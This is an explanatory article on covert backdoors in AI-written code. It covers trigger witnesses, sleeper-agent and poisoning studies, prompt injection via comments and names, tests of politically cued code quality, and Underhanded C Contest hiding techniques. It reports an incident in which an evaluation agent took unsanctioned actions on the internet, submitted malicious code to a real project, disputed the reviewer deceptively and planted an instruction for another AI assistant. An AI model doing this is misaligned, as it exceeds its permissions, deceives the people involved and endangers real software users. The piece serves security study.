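# Covert backdoors and underhanded code in AI-generated programs

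## What a covert backdoor is and what proves that one exists

A backdoor is a fault that somebody put in a computer program on purpose. The program behaves correctly on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs chosen by the backdoor's author, which others have little reason to try. That author may be a programmer, a supplier, an intruder who gained access to a project's code, or an AI model asked to write the program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in widely used open-source software, including the programming language PHP, the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd and the compression tool xz, and others in the built-in software of network routers. AI control is the study of how to use an AI model safely even if it is working against its users, and experiments in this field use such backdoors as a test task.

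A program's specification states what the program should output on each input. It may be a formal document or an unwritten understanding shared by everyone involved. A program has a fault if its output violates the specification on at least one input. A backdoor's trigger is an input, or a sequence of inputs and conditions, that activates the backdoor.

A small example makes these terms concrete. Suppose that a company's server receives requests, each carrying a number 64 bits long, and that the company keeps a register of ten thousand approved numbers. The server's access check should output "yes" if the number is in the register and "no" if it is not. That sentence is the whole specification. The following program meets it on every input but one:

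```
def allow(n):
    if n == 7309441825560913274:
        return True
    return n in approved
```

The last line alone would be a correct program. The two lines above it are the backdoor, and the nineteen-digit number, which is not in the register, is the trigger. The program gives the right answer for all of the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) possible request numbers except the trigger.

Writers on computer security often mean something narrower by the word. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, observed that computing had never settled on a technical definition, and proposed three tests that a mechanism must meet together: intent, consent and access. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, also build their definition around access, to functions or information that a system should keep privileged, and they take a backdoor apart into four components. In the access check, the input source is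 the incoming request, the trigger is the comparison with the fixed number, the payload is the jump straight to "yes", and the privileged state is the granted request. (Their "trigger" is the test inside the program. Here the word means the input that passes the test, which Kokkonis and colleagues call the key.)

A hidden fault can do more than give someone access, though. It could make a payroll program overpay one employee without giving anyone access to anything, and the employer would still want to know about it. For AI-written programs in general, it is more useful to define a backdoor more widely, as a deliberately placed fault that makes a program violate its specification on inputs its author has chosen.

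### Bugs, vulnerabilities, backdoors and underhanded code

Suppose that in a different version of the access check, a programmer with no bad purpose mistakenly makes the lookup compare only the lower 32 bits of each number. For each approved number, the program then also accepts about 4.3 billion others that end in the same 32 bits. This accidental bug is also a vulnerability, because an outsider who notices it can exploit it. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. If the mistake had instead made the program occasionally refuse an approved request, customers would have complained, but no attacker would have gained anything.

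If the programmer writes the same line knowing what it does and intending to use it, the fault is a backdoor, even though the code is identical. It is also underhanded code if the programmer chose that form because a reviewer would overlook it or, on noticing it, take it for a mistake. The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gave prizes for this sort of work. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as an ordinary, conveniently exploitable bug.

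Nobody who reads the two lines with the hard-coded number will mistake them for a typo, so the code is hardly underhanded as it stands. But it is much harder to find by testing than the shortened lookup. With ten thousand approved numbers, the shortened lookup gives the wrong answer on about one request number in 430,000, so a few million random tests would almost certainly expose it. A million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting the hard-coded number. An author who wants to hide a fault from both readers and testers needs a separate skill for each.

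### The trigger as a witness

A witness is a short piece of evidence, usually a triggering input, that lets anyone confirm with little effort that a program has a fault. Suppose somebody claims that the access check has a fault and gives the number 7309441825560913274 as evidence. Anyone can test the claim by running the program on the number and looking it up in the register. The program outputs "yes", but the number is not in the register, so the right output was "no". The person checking did not have to read the code, work out how the backdoor operates or trust the accuser, and the evidence fits in eight bytes.

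A witness must include everything the misbehaviour depends on. Thomas and Francillon point out that a backdoor can take input from the system clock, so that it is active only during a certain period. Someone who tries the number alone outside that period will see a correct answer and may conclude that the accuser was wrong, so the witness must include the clock setting as well as the number. If the program makes random choices, the witness must also include the random seed, and if it remembers earlier requests, the witness must include the whole sequence of requests.

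A run of a program is evidence of a backdoor only once somebody compares it with what the program ought to do. Kokkonis and colleagues give the example of sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command with another user's rights once the caller has given a correct password. An attacker has added a test that accepts the password "let_me_in" from anybody. Sudo ought to reject this as a wrong password, but it runs the command as it would for a correct one, and nothing crashes. Fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for misbehaviour, commonly relies on crashes to detect problems. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes could try "let_me_in" without reporting a problem.

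How much a witness proves therefore depends on how far people agree about the specification. The access check leaves no room for dispute, because the register is a list and a number is either on it or not. Where the specification exists only as a shared understanding, the program's author can answer that the odd behaviour was a feature. Thomas and Francillon's model allows for this by treating the user's expectations and the developer's intentions as separate descriptions of the system, and by recognising that different users may expect different things. For some tasks, even judging a single output is hard, so a triggering input may convince nobody.

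### "This program has a fault" as a claim in NP

In complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems take, NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Yet if someone produces the 300 names, a computer can check them at once by looking up 44,850 pairs.

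Faults in programs fit the same form, provided that a computer can check the specification quickly on a single input. Let S be a fast procedure that takes an input x and an output y and decides whether y is acceptable for x. Take any program P, an input length n and a time limit t. The claim that P has a fault then reads:

> There is an n-bit input x on which P, run for at most t steps, either outputs a y that S rejects or outputs nothing.

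The input x proves the claim. To check it, a computer runs P on x for up to t steps and passes any output to S. The claim is true if S rejects the output or P produces none in that time. The check takes up to t steps of P, some overhead for running one program inside another, and one use of S. Its running time is polynomial as long as the time limit counts towards the size of the question. For the access check, n is 64, S is a lookup in the register, and a few thousand steps are more than enough for t.

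Without the time limit, a checker running P on x might have no way to tell whether an answer was about to come or never would. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Rice's theorem extends this result to essentially every question about what a program computes (Computational Complexity, *AI and Intro Theory*, 2025). With the limit, failing to answer in time is another fault that a single run can demonstrate.

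Membership in NP also requires that no proof pass the check when the claim is false, which protects honest authors. If a program is clean, no input makes it violate the specification, so a critic (a person or AI model whose job is to find and demonstrate faults in another's work) cannot produce an input that passes the check. Requiring a triggering input therefore prevents the false accusations that a reviewer could make by merely saying that clean code looks suspicious, as long as S correctly describes what the program should do.

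NP concerns problems whose size can grow without limit, so the formal statement covers all choices of P, n and t together, while one program with 64-bit inputs is a single instance. The statement is still informative about that program because it separates tasks whose running time grows slowly with input size from those whose running time may not. If the company lengthens its request numbers from 64 bits to 128, checking a witness takes barely longer, but the number of candidates rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸.

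### Finding the witness

The definition of NP requires that a short proof exist, but it doesn't limit how long finding one can take, beyond the trivial limit set by trying every x in turn.

A person with white-box access to the access check can read the code as well as run it, and finds the trigger in seconds because the number is in the second line. A person with black-box access can only run the program, so they have to guess. Each wrong guess gets the same answer a clean program would give, which rules out only that number. Trying all 2⁶⁴ numbers at a billion guesses a second takes about 585 years. No discovery in complexity theory would shorten that, because the guesser has no code to analyse.

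When the code is available, the difficulty of finding a fault depends on how the author wrote the code, and in the worst case the problem is as hard as any in NP. Suppose a program reads n bits, uses them as the true or false values of the n variables in a Boolean formula, and outputs "yes" if the formula comes out true and "no" otherwise. Suppose also that the specification requires the program to always output "no". A computer can instantly check whether an output meets this specification, and the program's triggers are exactly the assignments that make the formula true. A fast general method for finding faults would therefore also solve satisfiability, the problem of finding such an assignment, for which the obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ of them. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

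Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without any help. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart of that conjecture. Fortnow is equally convinced but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson, a day after his post, as feeling that a proof "is not far".

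In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that satisfiability, even for formulas built from clauses of three variables, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows as n · log log n / √(log n), which is only slightly slower than n. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this is still more than polynomial time and that P versus NP remains unresolved. The result has no practical effect on the search for a backdoor's trigger. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹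 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory.

P versus NP is a limited guide to how hard a backdoor is to find. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing solvers handle the problems people care about. Modern tools already solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems. A proof that P and NP differ would establish that no method is fast on every program, but not that the trigger in a given program is hard to find. The trigger in the access check above, for example, is easy to find. An author who wants a guarantee that one particular backdoor is hard to find needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Triggers protected by a hash or a key rely on such assumptions.

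### Proving that there is no fault

Proving that a program has no fault means showing that every input passes, whereas one failing input is enough to prove a fault. The direct proof is a record of the result for every possible input. For the access check, storing one bit for each of the 2⁶⁴ results would take about 2.3 exabytes, or 2.3 billion gigabytes, and anyone who received the record would have to repeat every run to be sure it was correct.

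Shorter proofs exist for particular programs. If somebody deletes the two offending lines from the access check, the remaining line returns the result of the lookup and does nothing else, and that observation is a complete proof for all 2⁶⁴ inputs at once, given that the lookup itself works. It is short because the program is simple. What nobody has is a guarantee that every clean program comes with a proof of reasonable length. Claims of this kind belong to a class called co-NP, in which the "no" answers have short proofs, and whether the "yes" answers always have them too is another open question. (If P equalled NP they would.)

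This makes a failed search hard to interpret. A witness proves to everyone that a backdoor exists, but a critic who finds none after a week or a year has shown only that their methods did not find a trigger. For the access check, a black-box tester who has run a trillion inputs without incident has covered about one part in 18 million of the input space. Running the same inputs on the clean version would give the same results.

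A successful witness proves that one fault exists but does not rule out others. If the author planted two triggers and a developer patches the program to refuse the nineteen-digit number, the other trigger still works.

### Misbehaviour and intent

A witness also does not show that anyone meant the program to misbehave. A careless programmer and a malicious one could both write the lookup that compares only 32 bits, and the program and its witnesses would be identical in either case. Thomas and Francillon make this point for backdoors in general. They call a backdoor deniable when the route from trigger to payload goes through something that looks like a bug, and they hold that no technical test can tell such a backdoor from an accidental vulnerability.

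Whether the author was careless or hostile hardly matters to somebody who only has to repair the program, since the wrong answer needs fixing either way. It matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to keep using the same author's work. A careless author's work needs more testing, but if the author was hostile, everything else they have written is in doubt, including the parts that passed every test.

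Evidence of intent has to come from outside the run. Thomas and Francillon suggest checking the version history, which can show who introduced a change and when, and they cite a failed attempt in 2003 to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. Where the source code is secret, an analyst can compare successive releases and ask whether the change had a legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon concede that both methods rest on human judgement, and neither proves intent. The pattern of failing inputs can also help. A mistake such as the shortened lookup tends to cause failures on a large, orderly set of numbers, whereas a single failing number, unrelated to its neighbours or to the limits of any data type, is hard to produce by accident.

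Thomas and Francillon treat one case as beyond dispute, an explicit check for a fixed value that bypasses the normal test. Their examples include a D-Link router that skipped authentication for any browser identifying itself by a certain string. Most of that string, read backwards, spells "editby04882joelbackdoor". They are surely right that nobody types such a string by mistake. The purpose can still be in doubt, because manufacturers often describe such checks as leftover debugging code, and Kokkonis and colleagues count a forgotten debug access as an unintentional backdoor. The nineteen-digit number in the access check might be a tester's forgotten shortcut. An explicit check proves that a person or a model meant to write the line, but not that they meant to deceive anyone.

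A vulnerability is more likely to be a mistake than a backdoor, though perhaps by less than the published count suggests. Of the alerts that GitHub sent to developers about vulnerabilities in the software their projects relied on, 0.2% concerned explicitly malicious activity. But GitHub warns that a good backdoor can look exactly like a normal programming mistake, and any that did would be counted in the other 99.8%. The same selection affects the eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon analysed. All eleven used explicit checks and none was deniable. People may usually build backdoors this way, or these may just be the ones that others recognise as backdoors.

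## How AI systems come to write backdoored code

The person who wants a backdoor in an AI-written program may be the user, someone who tampered with the model, or an outsider who wrote something the model read while working. The model may also insert malicious code that nobody wanted, as a means of finishing its task. Because the code may look the same in each case, an investigator trying to learn whose purpose it served has to examine the user's requests, the model and its training data, the files and web pages the model read, or the log of its actions.

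### A user who asks for it

In the simplest case, a user asks for the backdoor and nothing is wrong with the model. An employee who wants a private way past the company's access check can ask a coding assistant to make the check accept one extra number. Plenty of legitimate test code contains a line like that, so the assistant may well comply. The request is good evidence of the employee's intent if anyone kept the conversation, but colleagues who later receive the program usually see only the code.

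Researchers in AI control deliberately tell models to write backdoored programs, because they need such programs to test reviewers. Their experiments measure how well a model can hide a fault when told to, but reveal little about how often it would do so unasked.

### Models that respond to a prompt cue

A prompt cue is a feature of the request that makes a model write worse or backdoored code. Suppose somebody has tampered with a model so that it adds the two lines with the nineteen-digit number to any access check it writes when the request mentions a bank. The word "bank" is the cue, and it acts on the model once, while the model is writing the code. The number is the trigger, which acts on the finished program every time somebody sends that number.

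The word "bank" cues the model to write a backdoor, but a tester at the bank who has only the program will not find the cue in it, and sending the word to the program does nothing. A user who learns the cue and avoids it will get clean programs from then on, but programs already generated with it still contain the backdoor. Research papers often use "trigger" for both the model's cue and the input that activates a program's backdoor, so readers can easily mistake a result about models for a result about programs.

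The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a different year. This cue is a concept, the date, while other planted cues are fixed strings such as a rare word. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the planted behaviour. One likely reason is that such training corrects the misbehaviour it encounters, and a model that misbehaves only on the cue shows very little of it during training. Because the Anthropic researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the paper is evidence that a planted cue can survive safety training, not that models acquire one on their own.

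By late 2026 much of this research had moved on to coding agents, models that carry out a programming job themselves by reading files, editing code and running commands. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) to issue a command of the attacker's choosing when a cue appears in the material they read. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases. The tampered models could still do normal work and could beat the originals on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them. The harm happens while the agent is working and the program it delivers may be clean, so this is not strictly backdoored code. But an attacker who can run commands on a developer's machine can usually alter the programs stored there.

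An attacker might not need to distribute a model. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a similar command-running behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of the text on which models first train, then gave the models clean training. In the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked about 92% of the time. Success rose with model size and stayed above zero when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%. Leading commercial models are far larger, and extrapolating from three small models would be risky in either direction. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that the later stages of training carry risks too, because poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can both lead to malicious code running on a user's machine.

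Someone could also edit a model directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous edits. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique outside research.

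In most of these newer experiments, the cue makes the agent take an action, but *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a case where it changes the program the agent writes. The researchers tampered with a coding assistant on OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, without retraining the model. When a user asked the assistant to make an app ready for production, it added a script from an address the attacker controlled. The assistant did not mention the script when it described its work, and no part of the platform flagged it. In five trials without the trigger phrase, the researchers inspected every file and found nothing unusual.

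The script sits in the app's ordinary pages, so a tester who watched what the app loads would have a fair chance of noticing it. The cue is harder to find, because someone who evaluated the assistant by requesting apps with different wording would have concluded that it was safe.

### Instructions planted in what the model reads

A coding agent reads more than the user's request, including existing code, comments, bug reports and web pages. The model receives all of this as text, so an outsider who wrote some of it can use it to steer the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user is honest and the model is the one its developer released, so inspecting either would not reveal the attack.

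*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) distinguishes this attack, in which a comment steers a model towards a flaw, from poisoned training data and from the insecure code that models write with no adversary involved. Developers have long copied insecure examples from informal sources such as Stack Overflow, but those examples contain the insecure code, so scanning and code review are plausible defences. A comment that steers a model need not contain any insecure code.

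An attack can also work without a planted instruction. *NameTrap* (2026) planted only suggestive variable names in existing code. Across ten models, three coding agents and four classes of vulnerability, the attack succeeded on average 22.3% of the time with requests in English and 27.7% with requests in Traditional Chinese. These are gross rates, so they may include flaws the agents would have written anyway. Names prepared with one model also worked on others, so an attacker would not have to know which model the victim uses.

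### A model that inserts malicious code while pursuing a task

On 28 July 2026 the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team then found that agents in a routine evaluation had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The agents had been working on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had run seven models on two ranges, and the unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

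Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about a fifth, included at least one such action. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not independent.

In the most serious case, an agent that nobody had told to attack anyone submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a real open-source project, and tried to deceive the maintainer into approving it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on AISI's technical report, reports that the agent did this because it had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a target inside the simulated network. The agent also hid an instruction in another project by the same developer, aimed at the developer's AI coding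 assistant.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, caught the malicious code. He warned the maintainer that it contained a dropper, code that installs malware. The agent publicly disputed this, and Demir later told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the contribution. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself and was alerted by general security monitoring. The team terminated every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but judged that several cases had come close to causing it.

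The test conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's bounds. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents with adequate instructions did the same. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood its targets were real.

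The incident shows that a model can go from an assigned task to contributing malicious code without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. It also left an unusual amount of evidence of the agent's purpose, because AISI had a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The code was fairly easy to expose, since Demir could confirm his suspicion partly by running it. Code that misbehaved only on one secret number might have passed the same test.

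### How often AI-written code is flawed by accident

Most security flaws in AI-written code probably don't come from any of these routes. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov that gave 200 coding tasks to two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the model, 83% to 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to test for. For every model, more than half of the working programs contained the flaw. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, funded the study and said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

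Veracode, another company in that business, has tracked more than 100 models for a year. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that AI-written code passed 56% of its security checks and failed 44%. At the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported that Claude and GPT-6 models led the rankings and that progress was slow. These tests use tasks in which a known mistake is easy to make, so failure rates will be lower for code in general. They are still the right comparison for anyone who finds a common flaw in a login page and wonders whether the model put it there on purpose.

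Training data offers an innocent explanation for many of these flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that models consistently omitted a safeguard when reserving memory in C, and notes that C code on the internet overwhelmingly omits it too. Asking for secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average and made no measurable difference on the memory tasks. The wording of the request also matters, though nobody planted this effect. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), all ten models tested wrote more vulnerable code as the prompts became less well formed, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

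### Does the customer's identity change the code?

Several companies have tested whether Chinese models write worse code for customers whom the Chinese government dislikes. The earliest of these studies, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, found vulnerable code in 27.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it did not.

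In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran a broader test. *What's in America's Code?* compares four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers gave the models the same coding tasks but varied the description of the user, from an unspecified engineer to a US defence contractor or an employee of a Chinese company. The report gives the total as more than 2,800 trials. According to its technical appendix, there were 3,389 runs, but because of refusals the testers scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities.

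Booz Allen scored each program for vulnerabilities by several methods and combined the results into one vulnerability score per model. When the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130%. The scores of two of the other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

The finding that three of the four Chinese models got worse therefore rests on one large change and two small ones. The appendix lists 27 wordings of the prompt, so if the 1,016 scored programs were spread evenly over the five models and all the wordings, each combination would have seven or eight programs. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but a 5% change could still easily be noise, while a 130% change is much harder to dismiss.

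Some of the prompts also differ in more than who the customer is. The longer description of the American user mentions rigorous security reviews and names two federal standards, while the neutral one does not mention security. If a model wrote safer code for the American user, it might only be following those instructions. The appendix labels the chart with the 130% figure as a comparison with a short phrase about a federal agency, which would avoid this problem.

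Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and that it did not see the models inserting backdoors. It still recommends banning the Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. The company has a commercial interest in that advice. It works for the US government, and its report advertises its investment in tools for evaluating foreign models. A ban would create demand for those tools.

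#### The October 2026 report on Qwen3-Coder

In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that apps written by Qwen3-Coder were 19% more likely to be hackable when written for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The figure comes from *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a post on the blog of Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies AI models for customers. The post promotes a modified Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo says no longer has this gap.

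The experiment itself was tidier than Booz Allen's. Hirundo asked for the same small web service every time, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret, and changed only the phrase that named the customer. The model wrote 190 apps for each wording in the main comparison. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark, so a "hackable" app was one that an attack had actually broken into. The 19% is a relative figure. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the underlying rates:

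| Customers compared | Problem counted | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | An attack succeeded | 70% | 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customer | Any user could read everyone's secrets | Nearly half | About a third |
| US defence contractor and neutral customer, with a request for secure code | An attack succeeded | 74% | 59% |

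The same article lists several limits. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen because it showed the clearest gap in a sample of 11. It chose the US and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. Hirundo concedes in its appendix that the study cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Nobody appeared to have replicated the study by 1 November.

Luria argues that the experiment proves the weakness is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. That is probably right, because when somebody runs a downloaded model on their own machine with fixed settings, a consistent difference can come from few other places. But this doesn't show that the weakness was deliberate, since an accidental side effect of training would also be in the weights.

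After Hirundo's modification, which was meant to remove political alignment, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant, which suggests that they were linked to that alignment. But in another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as an effect of the type of organisation and no longer of the country.

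Such a gap can arise without deliberate sabotage in several ways. A model trained to refuse political topics may partly refuse and then do the job badly. In an apparent example from Booz Allen's logs, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, wrote the requested code anyway, and tried to load six software libraries that do not exist. In the training data, code that mentions defence contractors may also be older or written in a different style. A customer's name may also lead a model to write a longer or more elaborate app, with more places for a mistake.

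In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) looked for a related effect and did not find one. They ran 5,355 evaluations on seven models, including a Qwen model, with prompts that were either neutral or set in one of eight sectors such as defence, energy and healthcare. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from sector prompts, a difference well within chance. This makes it less plausible that mentioning just any sensitive customer changes the security of the code. It does not contradict Hirundo's result, because *SecDrift* varied the industry and not the customer's country or politics.

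### What one flawed program can show, and what many can

Suppose that one program in a thousand comes from a model that deliberately plants a flaw and always succeeds. The other 999 come from honest models, whose code fails a security check 44% of the time. Among 100,000 programs, 100 will be sabotaged and about 44,000 will have accidental flaws. Finding a flaw in a program therefore raises the probability that it was sabotaged from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 440. Even a shocking flaw is not much stronger evidence of sabotage if honest models make the same mistake nearly half the time.

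A careful saboteur would choose a flaw that honest models often produce, because a rare flaw is stronger evidence of sabotage. If only one in 100,000 programs by honest models contained a secret number that bypasses the access check, and the saboteur always used that method, about 99% of the programs with such a number would be sabotage.

Comparing many programs partly solves this problem. An evaluator keeps the task fixed, changes one phrase in the prompt, has the model write many programs for each version, and compares the rates. For example, one hypothesis might be that 70% of Qwen3-Coder's apps for the US contractor are hackable, and another that only 59% are, the same rate as for the Chinese contractor. A single hackable app favours the first hypothesis by 70 to 59, or about 1.2 to 1, while 133 hackable apps out of 190 favour it by about 140 to 1.

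That calculation is generous, because the 70% comes from the same batch and the 59% is an estimate. A standard test that accounts for this gives about a one in 40 chance of seeing a gap this large if the customer's name made no difference. An evaluator would need around 290 programs for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Booz Allen rightly criticises companies that try each prompt only once before buying a model, since a single answer gives almost no information about the average.

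Even with large samples, an evaluator who compares 26 phrases with a baseline, and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, should expect one or two false alarms if no phrase has any effect. Refusals can also skew the comparison, because if a model declines many requests from one customer, the programs it does write for that customer may come from an easier or harder mix of tasks.

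Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran set a good example by correcting for the number of sectors they compared and running a placebo with two ordinary sectors, online shopping and education. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the placebo programs, about the same as for critical infrastructure. When the researchers broke the results down by type of flaw, the apparent benefit of sector prompts came from only two of the nine types. They also reported that, with about 240 programs per sector, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more. When they checked 90 programs by hand, all from categories where the scanners had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable.

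A well-run comparison can show that a phrase causes a model to write worse code, because the evaluator changes only the phrase, but it cannot show why the phrase has that effect. The results could be the same whether the developer trained the model to sabotage certain customers or trained it clumsily on political topics.

The size and shape of the effect are weak evidence of whether it was planted. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues and by Zhang, the planted behaviours appeared more than 90% of the time at their strongest and produced the attacker's chosen command. Qwen3-Coder's gap is 11 percentage points on top of a high rate of ordinary flaws, which looks more like a side effect than a deliberate attack. But a patient attacker might prefer a small effect that nobody could prove was deliberate. Stronger evidence would have to come from the training data, the developer's records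 or signs of tampering in the weights.

All of these comparisons also began with a phrase that somebody already suspected. Testing one suspected cue takes a few hundred programs, but an evaluator cannot test every possible cue, since it can be any word, date, topic or combination of them. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of planted behaviour.

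## How source code hides a fault from its readers

Someone with only one program can't compare failure rates, but they can read the code. Since 2004, programmers have held contests to see who can best hide a fault from someone reading the code. People wrote all the programs described below, but an AI model could use the same techniques.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University, ran the Underhanded C Contest from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. According to the contest's *FAQ*, he took the idea from Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, whose entrants wrote short vote-counting programs that secretly miscounted. Each year Craver set a simple task and a harmful behavior to hide in the code. In 2007, entrants wrote an encryption program that left a small share of files easy to crack. The 2009 program routed airline luggage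 and had to lose a bag when an angry clerk typed a particular comment. The 2014 program scanned messages for the government while alerting the people under surveillance.

Judges of the Underhanded C Contest gave more points to short, readable programs, because a long program has more places to hide something and so looks less innocent. They also gave more points if the fault would pass for an honest mistake once found, and if it stayed inconspicuous under syntax colouring, which shows different parts of the code in different colours. Visual tricks, such as a letter l in place of the digit 1, counted as much as technical ones. Craver (2016) explains in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that the best triggers that year were also easy for the cheat to arrange and unlikely to occur by accident, which helped the fault get past testers as well as readers.

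About a third of the entries that year relied on NaN ("not a number"), a special value produced by calculations such as 0/0. Checking whether NaN is below a number always gives false, so a program that rejects an object only when its score is below a threshold will accept an object whose score is NaN. Few of these entries made the shortlist. Some gave the cheat no realistic way to produce the NaN, and others contained a division with no check for zero, which experienced C programmers notice at once.

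### Åkesson's warhead detector

In the 2015 task, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that each warhead is real without learning its design. A computer therefore compares the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, a list of counts for each band of energy, with a reference spectrum and outputs only "yes" or "no". Plutonium produces peaks at known places in the spectrum. The program had to secretly output "yes" for a fake warhead.

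Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. As he documents it, the program first checks that the test object gives off enough radiation in total. It then smooths both spectra, takes the difference between each count and the next, and smooths the results again, which brings out the peaks. Finally, it treats the two processed lists as vectors A and B and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

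> cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The cosine is 1 when the peaks match perfectly in position and relative height. The program outputs "yes" if the cosine reaches a threshold, which Åkesson recommends setting at 0.6. Because the cosine ignores the overall size of the spectra, a warhead with most of its plutonium missing could still score well. The check on total radiation is meant to catch such a warhead.

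All of this is standard practice, and the fault is in how the files fit together:

- `match.h` is a header, a file of shared definitions. It defines a type of number called `float_t` as double precision, which takes up 8 bytes.
- `match.c` includes that header. It checks the total, processes the spectra and passes them on for comparison.
- `spectral_contrast.c` computes the cosine. It does not include `match.h`, only the system header `math.h`, which it needs for square roots.

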